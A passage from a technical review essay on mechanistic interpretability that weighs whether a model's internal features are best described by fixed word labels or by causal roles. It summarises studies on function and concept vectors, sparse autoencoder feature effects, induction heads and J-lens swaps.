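Subtracting set B affects the size of the overlaps. Eighteen constructs, including loops and comprehensions, have a token with a second grammatical use, and for these Wilam put some examples of the second use into set B. On average, these examples make up nearly a fifth of the set. Suppose the share is exactly a fifth, and that each neuron below has z = 1 when it responds and z = 0 otherwise.

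| What the neuron responds to | Entry for the loop | Entry for the comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Loops only | 1 | −0.2 |
| Comprehensions only | −0.2 | 1 |
| Both, but not "for" in strings or comments | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "For" anywhere | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that serves both uses ranks below the specialist in each column, so it is more likely to be excluded. The selection method therefore lowers the overlap, although a penalty of a fifth seems too small to explain the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.87.

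The bottom row raises a more serious problem. A neuron that responds to the word wherever it appears gets an entry of zero and can't be a carrier, so this method can't discover neurons for the word itself. The method measures overlap after subtracting the word's own contribution, so the low overlap between loops and comprehensions is weak evidence that the word matters little inside the model. This objection applies less to the comparison of two tokens. Subtracting each token's own contribution should make the two kinds of loop look more alike, yet half of their carriers still differ.

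The choice of prompts can change such results substantially. In the companion study, neurons that left one construct's carriers seemed to move towards constructs that shared a token with it, at up to 1.77 times the chance rate. When Wilam excluded pairs in which the shared token appeared in only one of a construct's two sets of prompts, the rate fell below chance.

### Agreement between words

English also has cases of one use under different words. "These dogs", "the dogs bark" and "the girl hurt herself" each contain two words that have to match, though the words have little in common. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for shared units in seven models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct sentence and a slightly altered incorrect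 one. For each kind, they selected the 1 per cent of residual-stream coordinates, across all layers, whose activations differed most between correct and incorrect sentences.

Two random selections would have 1 per cent of their units in common. The three types of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other kinds of grammar. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the same kind of contrast by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from a drop of 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

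The units that subject–verb and pronoun agreement share are a problem for a strict label view, because no one word or list of words goes with agreement in general. The view could identify these units by the words they promote only if "bark" and "herself" counted as one category. The evidence fits the role view better, but its support is limited. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units that respond to errors, so the shared ones may respond to a mismatch without helping to choose the right word. And at least three quarters of the units for one type of agreement aren't used for another, which fits a theory of similar roles better than one that requires identical roles.

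### One relation in three formats

A relation such as "is the opposite of" can also appear in different forms. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the examples in its prompt. They can capture the task in a function vector, the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task there.

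*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether the function vector for a relation stays the same when the question's format changes. The models tested were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 72 billion. The seven relations were antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

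To find the attention heads for the function vectors, the researchers mismatched the examples in a prompt, so that "house" was followed by "cold" and "eagle" by "small". They then patched in one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They built the function vectors from the heads with the largest average effects.

They also built concept vectors from heads chosen without regard to effects. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity of its outputs on every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table of 1s for pairs with the same relation and 0s for all other pairs. A head scores highly if its outputs are alike whenever the relation is the same, whatever the format.

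Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama, so format mattered more than relation. Concept vectors grouped by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type. Function vectors still clustered by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters, so the letter answers were not the cause.

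The concept vectors are stable partly because Opiełka and colleagues picked the heads for stability. But the method did not guarantee that these heads would differ from the ones that drive the task. In the larger Llama, the ranking by stability and the ranking by effect on the task shared none of their top 20 heads and six of their top 100. In the smaller Llama, they shared 28 of their top 100.

### Steering with the two kinds of vector

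The two kinds of vector also steer differently. In one test, each prompt mixed three antonym pairs with two English-to-French translations and ended with a new word, such as "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector.

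| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and the bracket precedes the letter in a multiple-choice answer. The function vector therefore encodes the format as well as the relation. Over all seven relations, function vectors generally gave larger gains when the formats matched, while concept vectors gave smaller gains that shrank less when the formats differed. Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt has already introduced but not to start one.

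These vectors were inserted into the model at ten times their natural size, which raises the usual doubt about strong steering. An earlier study somewhat reduces that doubt. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) used function vectors at their natural size, with more heads in each, and also found that they transferred between formats less well than concept vectors.

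### Perpendicular vectors with similar effects

Perpendicular directions can have the same total effect, as u and q do in the four-coordinate model, so the near-perpendicular function vectors don't show whether the model has separate concepts of antonyms for open questions and multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by patching between formats in the larger Llama. When they put a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open questions in English, the probability of the right answer rose by up to 0.23. In the other direction, it rose by no more than 0.02. The multiple-choice representation can thus produce some of the effects of the open-ended one, but there is little sign of the reverse. On the role view, the two have overlapping roles and are not the same concept.

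Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested on a larger scale whether geometry predicts effects. Nadaf made function vectors by a different method, subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. The study used 12 tasks and six models, with eight wordings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For 4,032 ordered pairs of wordings, Nadaf measured how well the vector from one steered the model on the other. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between the two vectors explained at most another 1.1 per cent of the variation in success. This suggests that a low cosine between two function vectors is poor evidence that they do different things. However, Nadaf's wordings differ less than open questions differ from multiple choice.

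Function vectors are hard to fit into the label view. An antonym vector has to promote "sweet" after "salty" and "dirty" after "clean", so it has no single word that it always promotes. Nadaf found that even vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy gave incoherent token lists when read through the unembedding. Averaging over contexts, as the J-lens does, would presumably not help much, because the promoted word changes with every input. A label theorist could label antonym vectors "opposite", but that would describe how the promoted word relates to the input, not which word is promoted.

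Concept vectors raise the same difficulty. Opiełka and colleagues took antonym vectors from English prompts and added them to prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English. The vectors promoted the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) after "vivo" (alive), and not its English equivalent. The relation stays fixed, but the promoted word depends on the rest of the prompt, just as the effects of some SAE features depend on context.

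Concept vectors are also a problem for the role view. They look more like a general concept of antonyms than function vectors do, yet when Opiełka and colleagues patched between formats in their 2025 study, none of the top five concept-vector heads was ever among the five heads with the largest effects. They also found that the concept vector sometimes matched the right relation when the model gave a wrong answer. If a representation counts as the concept because of its effects, the most stable representation of antonyms is at best a minor part of the model's concept of them. A role theorist can reply that a role covers all contexts, including prompts where two tasks compete, and there the concept vectors do have an effect. The study found no stable vector for "previous" or "next", and prompts about those relations grouped by the kind of list or symbol they contained, which gives little support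 to either view.

### Meaning and spelling

Models also use partly separate machinery for what a word means and how it is spelled. A token induction head copies text one token at a time. If "waxwing" has already appeared as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", then at the next "w" the head attends to the earlier "ax" and raises its probability. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind, concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning. They patched the output of each head at the point where a repeated word was about to begin, and measured the effect on the word's second token. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably copying the whole word.

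The highest-ranking concept heads and token heads hardly overlapped in any of four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 2, the researchers replaced the outputs of the concept heads with their averages on ordinary text. The model got worse at translating and at finding synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When they did the same to the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy English words in both cases, since either kind of head can do it. Results for the token heads were less clear in Pythia.

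Feucht and colleagues also patched between languages. They took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and put them into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese for "child". When they instead patched the heads behind function vectors from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the word in the German–Russian prompt, but into English. Despite the similar names, concept induction heads carry the meaning of a particular word, whereas the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues carry a relation between words. Concept induction heads also overlap with the heads behind function vectors, and in both Llama models the same head ranked first for both roles.

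Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used these heads to separate meaning from spelling within a single activation of Llama 2. What a head writes to the residual stream depends on two weight matrices, V and O. Summing their products over 80 concept heads gives one matrix,

L = Σ O V,

which extracts from an activation the information that those heads usually copy. The researchers then tried analogies such as

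L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) ≈ L(Beijing).

The nearest candidate was the right word 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the unprocessed activations. A matrix from the token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verbs, whose form depends on agreement more than on meaning, worked only with the token-head matrix.

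A label theorist therefore has to define labels by either spelling or meaning. If labels are tokens, "child" and its Chinese equivalent are different labels, although the same head outputs can lead the model to produce either. If labels are categories that hold across languages, they fit the results well, but the theorist again needs a standard of sameness beyond the wording. Patching between languages already gives the role view a suitable test, close to its swapping criterion. So far the test covers only the model's choice of translation, and the two states might differ in their other effects.

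Feucht and colleagues also give an example with the two uses of "for". They asked Llama 3 to copy a Python loop that collects every other item of a list. With 32 token heads disabled, the model wrote a comprehension instead. This is a single case in a different model from Wilam's, but it shows that whether two uses count as the same depends on the criterion. The grammatical use of "for" differs between the two programs, but both programs do the same job.

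## Features whose effect changes with the context

We can compare the causal roles of two features only if we can describe what each one does. This is simplest when a feature has a fixed effect, meaning that it pushes the scores (logits) of the same words in the same direction whenever it is active. Such a feature would suit both views, because its causal role would amount to a label. But a feature that helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt can't have a fixed effect, since the word to copy varies between prompts. Hoang and colleagues measured how common fixed effects are by removing the same SAE feature in many prompts and comparing how the logits changed.

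### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues borrow the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A variable can hold a value, such as the number 5, or a pointer, which is the address where a value is stored. If the stored value changes, following the same pointer gives a different result. By analogy, a value-like feature carries fixed information, such as which country a city is in, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, whose result depends on the prompt.

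The features come from three SAEs applied about halfway through Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 65,536 features, and the three types (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK) differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. To find pointer-like features, the researchers used four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule.

| Task | What the prompt contains | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Random words that include "all berry enlarged", then "all berry" again at the end | "enlarged" |
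| Word Content | Examples that pair "produce" and "smell" with "find", then a new list with both words in it | "find" |
| PrOntoQA | The rule that every storpist is a stopin, then a question about a new storpist | "stopin" |
| Token Translation | English words with their German translations, then "apple" | "Apfel" |

The first three tasks use random or invented words, so knowledge from training helps little. Translation is a mixed case, because the prompt specifies the task but the German word has to come from training.

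For each task, the researchers collected 50,000 examples that the model answered correctly, with 50 queries for each of 1,000 templates or sets of demonstrations. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token in at least 90 per cent of examples and was similarly reliable within nearly every group of 50. This left between 4 and 78 features per task, depending on the SAE. Some qualified for more than one task. Four of the five TopK features for literal copying also qualified for Word Content, as we would expect if the two tasks share an operation.

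The value-like features come from the RAVEL test with Paris and Tokyo. The researchers searched for the smallest set of features that could change only the answer about the country. The search still kept 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, 2,828 from the TopK SAE and 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU set is a fifth of that SAE's features, so probably not all of them carry information about a country.

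### Removing the pointer-like features

A feature can be active throughout a task without contributing to it. Hoang and colleagues tested for this by removing all of a task's selected features at the last token. They measured accuracy on examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. For comparison, they also removed 20 random sets of the same size, made up of features that were active about as often and as strongly. The table gives accuracy after removing the selected features, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

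| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Word Content | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Token Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

Removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on Word Content to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine comparable random features left it at 93.6 per cent. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing random ones in all twelve cases, although the difference for the ReLU SAE on literal copying was only 2.6 points. Removing the 78 ReLU features for PrOntoQA did much less damage than removing the 20 Matryoshka features, so the choice of SAE affects how much of a task its features account for. Each set was removed as a whole, so these results don't show that every feature in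 it matters.

### From one effect to a cloud

The next step was to measure the features one at a time. For each prompt, the researchers encoded the model's activation as feature strengths and decoded them to get a reconstruction. They then set one feature's strength to zero and decoded again. After running the rest of the model on both versions, they subtracted one set of logits from the other:

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

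Both runs start from the SAE's reconstruction, so its errors affect both, and the feature is the only difference between them.

Removing a feature with direction d and strength z subtracts zd from the residual stream. This immediate change differs between prompts only in size. Applying the unembedding to d would also give the same list of tokens every time, so every feature has a fixed label by direct effect. Differences in the pattern of Δ between prompts therefore come from the later layers and the final rescaling.

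Repeating the measurement on up to 64 prompts gives a cloud of effects, in a space with one dimension for each token in the vocabulary. Hoang and colleagues scale each effect to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and measure how well the directions agree. Their concentration score is the mean cosine similarity between the effects in different prompts:

C = Σ (vᵢ · vₖ) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ k

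Here vᵢ is the scaled effect in prompt i, and n is the number of prompts. With four prompts, the score is the average cosine over the six pairs.

| Effects in the four prompts | Cosines of the six pairs | C |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | six of 1 | 1 |
| All perpendicular to one another | six of 0 | 0 |
| Two along u and two along −u | two of 1, four of −1 | −1/3 |

In the last row, the feature always acts along the same axis but reverses its effect in half the prompts. With 64 prompts split evenly, its score would be −1/63, almost the same as the score for unrelated effects. A low score could therefore come from either pattern, and further tests are needed to tell them apart.

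A cloud counts as a ray, meaning one stable direction, if C is at least 0.80. Otherwise the researchers check whether the effects lie along one axis in both directions, form several tight bundles, fit within a few dimensions, or vary in only a few dimensions around a stable average. Clouds that fail these tests may count as diffuse, but some fit none of these descriptions.

### The shapes of the clouds

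The following totals combine the results for the three SAEs. They exclude 8,750 value-like features with too few usable prompts, and include each pointer-like feature once for every task it qualified for.

| Shape of the cloud | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction (ray) | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| One axis, both directions | 0 | 14 (0.1%) |
| Several bundles | 0 | 12 (0.1%) |
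| Low-dimensional | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No shape identified | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |

Hardly any features of either kind have a single stable direction, or ray. Rays make up a larger share of the pointer-like group, but three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The clearest difference is that low-dimensional clouds are much more common among value-like features, where they make up 14 per cent of the clouds for the ReLU SAE, 36 per cent for TopK and 30 per cent for Matryoshka.

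Hoang and colleagues suggest why even a feature for France might have different effects in different contexts. Removing it could make "Japan" more likely in a prompt about countries and "Spanish" more likely in a prompt about languages. These changes would be related, but no single direction would describe them all.

The cut-off for a ray is strict. A feature whose effects had a mean cosine of 0.6 and otherwise varied at random would fail the test and probably be classed as a diffuse or unidentified cloud, even though its effects would have a good deal in common. Someone who thinks that sameness of role comes in degrees would therefore learn more from the scores themselves than from the number of rays.

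The two groups are also hard to compare because the researchers selected them with different procedures. A pointer-like feature had to be active on nearly every prompt in a task, so the researchers tested it on prompts with many different answers. A value-like feature might be active only for French cities, and then the right answer would often be "France". Its effects could look more consistent for that reason alone. No feature from the four tasks was also in the RAVEL group, but because the selection rules were so different, this is weak evidence that the two groups are separate kinds of feature.

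### Copying as an operation

A diffuse cloud can hide a very regular role. Suppose that removing a copying feature lowers the score of the word to be copied by a fixed amount a and has no other effect:

Δ(w) = −a if w is the word to copy in this prompt, and 0 otherwise

Two prompts with different words to copy then have perpendicular effects. In a large sample spread evenly over m words, about one pair of prompts in m shares a word, so C is about 1/m. With 50 words, C is 0.02, and the feature's average effect on each word is a fiftieth of its effect when that word is the one to copy, so a lens that averages over contexts would show very little.

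This feature has a causal role but no fixed label by total effect. We have to describe its role as an operation, such as raising the score of whatever word followed the same phrase earlier. This operation produces a different direction in the output for each prompt, so no single direction can represent it. The role view's swapping criterion still works here, because two copying features can have the same effect in every context even if that effect changes between contexts. Labelling such a feature "the copied word" would not give it a fixed label, for the same reason that "opposite" did not give one to the antonym vectors.

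The diffuse clouds in Gemma are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because a feature with irregular effects would also produce a diffuse cloud. Keeping the word to be copied the same while varying the rest of the prompt could distinguish the two explanations. If the feature supports copying, the cloud should then tighten towards a ray.

An attention head in a much smaller model provides clearer evidence. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "kc = f", in which the letters stand for different things in every sequence. When the fact the model needs has already appeared, one head attends to the answer in that fact and promotes that letter. Patching this head's output into a sequence with nothing to copy raised the probability of the copied letter by 0.91 on average, while no other head had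 an effect above 0.08. When the researchers added a conflicting fact, "kc = j", the head attended to both answers and promoted both letters.

The head's mistakes are especially useful for identifying its role. In some of these algebraic systems, ck and kc have different answers, but the head may copy the answer to one when the model needs the other. Todd and colleagues found that it promoted the letter it attended to more than 97 per cent of the time, even when that letter was wrong. "Promote the attended letter" explains both the right and the wrong answers, but "promote the right answer" can't explain the wrong ones. The task makes this result likely, since the letters keep changing their meaning and a head that always promoted the same letter would be useless. The result shows that models can learn such components, but not that they are common in models trained on ordinary text.

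Components that promote the same word can also differ in the operations they perform. For example, token induction heads and concept induction heads can both promote the next piece of "waxwing". Feucht and colleagues scored heads on both kinds of copying and found that the two scores were negatively correlated in Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and uncorrelated in Llama 3.

### Input features and output features

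Some features have an obvious label but do little to make the model write text that matches it. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. They give every feature an input score and an output score, both starting from the twenty tokens that the unembedding matrix ranks highest for the feature's direction.

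The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that now ranks highest:

output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

The full definition subtracts the same quantity measured without steering, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the token's probability. The "primary" feature discussed earlier has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has scores of 0 and 0.81. For an output feature, the direct effect is a good guide to the total effect, at least on this prompt.

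Most features scored high on at most one measure, and features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Hoang and colleagues studied features from near those layers, which may be one reason so few had a fixed effect.

A few features scored high on both, but they often mainly promoted words that go with the label rather than the label itself. For example, one feature activates on "contact" and has "contact" as the top token on its list, but steering with it made the model repeatedly write "lenses". This feature seems to indicate that the model has just read "contact", and later layers respond by predicting what usually comes next.

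The distinction is useful for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. But a test on one prompt can't show that an effect is stable. A copying feature would score badly on the prompt "In my experience," because there is nothing to copy, and a researcher might then discard a feature that matters a lot in other prompts.

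### Features for a single word

Features that respond to only one word and its variants are the best candidates for a fixed label. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that such features are rare. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of about 295,000 features met their main definition, and 91 per cent of those were in the first layer.

For their causal tests, Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions lie unusually close to one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features. This is good evidence that a feature's label can match its effect. But they averaged each feature's effect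 over all the places where it was active, so a small, steady effect would look the same as a large effect in a few contexts.

The effects also depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.18 with one family of SAEs and 0.26 with another. In the first quarter, the figures were 0.006 and 0.02. Removing early features did more to disrupt the logit lens's predictions in later layers, so features with the same kind of label had different causal roles at different depths.

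The effect also depended on the choice of SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the fall in the logit was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one SAE family but in only 9 of 26 with the other. Among features matched by token within the same models, those from one family also had larger effects on later layers. Two features in the same model can therefore have the same label but different causal roles, depending on which SAE produced them.

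### The same question in a different format

The effects of copying features change because the right answer changes. A change in a feature's effect would be more troubling if the question stayed the same. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two Gemma 3 models in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They used multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and varied the punctuation of the options, the phrase that introduces the answer, and the order of the choices.

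The researchers first looked for features whose activations predicted wrong answers and screened out those that mainly tracked the format. They then amplified or suppressed 55 of the remaining features and measured the change in the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any wrong letter. Changing these features at the text of the question or the options shifted the margin by an average of 0.187 in absolute value, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features.

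The selected features therefore had some extra influence, but in no consistent direction. Changes towards and away from the right answer nearly cancelled out, leaving an average of +0.002 for interventions on the question and −0.005 for those on the options. Across formats and answer orders, the effects of the selected features were not clearly more consistent in sign than those of random features. Strengthening the intervention steadily increased the size of the effect in only about half of the cases.

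Some of the instability could come from how Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured it. Suppose a feature always promotes the letter A. Its label is fixed, but it raises the margin when A is correct and lowers it when reordering the answers makes A wrong. The screening might miss this feature because it was based on when features were active, not on which letters they promoted. A copying feature consistently favors the right answer, but the letter it promotes changes with the order. Whether an effect counts as stable therefore depends on what we hold constant when comparing contexts. This explanation works less well for format changes, which don't change the correct letter.

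### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A component can pass several causal tests in one prompt and still not carry its supposed content into another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to attention heads:

- Necessity: removing the head damages performance on a task.
- Decodability: a probe can identify the task from the head's output.
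- Repair: after the head has been removed, restoring its normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving its output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the first one.

The models were versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. One head in Qwen's first layer seemed a promising candidate for representing the addition of times. Removing it damaged the model's answers, and restoring its output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

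Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that required adding hours to a time and patched it into a prompt that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts required the same operation, it rose by 1.338. The patch seems to have carried over general information about the source prompt, with no sign of anything specific to addition.

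Six heads and two groups of five heads passed the first three tests, but all failed the fourth. The source prompt's answer either hardly moved (by only 0.001 for one Llama head) or moved no more than in the controls. The full set of controls covered about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task.

These failures would mean little if the test could not detect a transferable operation. To check this, Quirke added a function vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to the transfer test. The intervention worked better in a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact internal state for the operation, and a similar intervention overrode the prompt 94 per cent of the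 time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control. However, that state was in the residual stream of a toy model, so the test might still miss an operation carried by attention heads in a large model.

Adding a residual-stream direction also failed to switch the operation in Qwen. A probe could easily distinguish whether a problem such as (a ± b) × c required addition or subtraction. But when Quirke added the corresponding direction, the model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The direction had almost no effect one way, so the two results are not equally strong evidence. They make a large effect unlikely at the layer tested, but the model may represent the operation elsewhere or in several places.

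Another explanation is that a head's output doesn't contain the operation the head performs. The copying head in the algebra model always copies, but its output in a particular sequence promotes the letter it has just copied. Moving that output to another sequence moves the letter, while the ability to copy stays in the head's weights. A failed transfer is therefore evidence that a head's output doesn't represent addition, but the head may still help the model add.

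## Whether the directions that name a concept also do its work

Researchers usually find a feature or a head and then work out what it means. The J-lens lets them start from the label. Every token has its own J-lens vector, so an experimenter can turn down the vector for "spider", turn up the one for "ant", and see what changes. If only the model's words change, the vector may be just a good label, but if unstated reasoning steps also change, the vector plays part of the concept's causal role.

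Gurnee and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare J-space to the global workspace, which one theory of consciousness describes as a shared store that makes a small selection of the brain's information available to many processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives the theory a mechanistic, testable form. In the published set of commentaries, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) disclose that the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so they were not entirely outsiders. Nanda offers no strong opinion on the analogy with the brain, but is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. This narrower claim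 is the one relevant to labels and causal roles.

### Swapping one word for another

The main tool is a swap. Take an activation h and the J-lens vectors for two words, such as "soccer" and "rugby". We can write h as

h = a · v(soccer) + b · v(rugby) + rest,

where the rest is perpendicular to both vectors. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone:

new h = b · v(soccer) + a · v(rugby) + rest.

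Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it in one word, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction at every token position, it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen such categories, swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

This is unsurprising, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make words more likely. A harder test uses concept vectors derived without the J-lens. To get each vector, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When both parts were rescaled to the same size, swapping the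 J-space part succeeded on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

The vectors also do more than push the model to say a word immediately. In another test, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. Adding the vector for "lightning" to the user's message made the model name lightning as the thought, but did not make it say the word earlier in its reply.

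### Steps the model never says

Tests based on a model's reports still favour J-space, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. Silent reasoning is a fairer test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

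In one case, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". It answered with the Chinese for "big", but the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answered. Replacing those with "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese for "long". In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

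The researchers again compared J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they averaged activations over texts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. The table compares the results with those for reports.

| What the researchers swapped | Reports: new item in the top five | Unspoken steps: answer changed to match |
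|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of an independent vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence, because the definition of a J-lens vector doesn't guarantee that later layers will use it as the input to a further step. Each partial swap also left the other part of the vector pointing to the original concept, and the J-space part usually determined the result even though it was much smaller. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space.

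In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate ("France") took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer ("Paris"). Nanda finds this convincing evidence against a simpler explanation, in which the model has a general direction for Frenchness that gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with one for capitals. If that were right, swapping "France" would change the capital without any intermediate step, and both swaps should work equally well at the same depth.

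Nanda's own replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, gives less support to the claim that labelled directions carry unspoken steps. Swaps between languages worked, but on multi-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, as the simpler explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could manage were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed altogether, which he attributes to experimenter error or a weaker model. The best evidence for the claim therefore comes from Claude models, and it is unclear how far it extends to others.

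### One vector, several questions

A representation of France should help a model answer questions about its capital, its language and its continent. A direction that helps with only one question might belong to a narrow circuit. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that asked different questions. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve pairs of words for each question, for a total of 192 trials. The answer changed to the correct one for the swapped-in word in 76 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

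These totals count each question separately, so they don't show how often one swap changed all four answers. Swaps worked best for countries, whose vectors were strongly active before the swap, and badly for number words, whose vectors were weakly active. The model may do small sums without J-space, or it may represent numbers along directions that the vectors for "three" and "four" miss.

The model's weights support the same conclusion. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, while they barely amplified the directions that individual neurons write. But in the earlier part of this band, MLPs amplified the SAE features most closely aligned with J-space even more than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

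### From a name to a set of words

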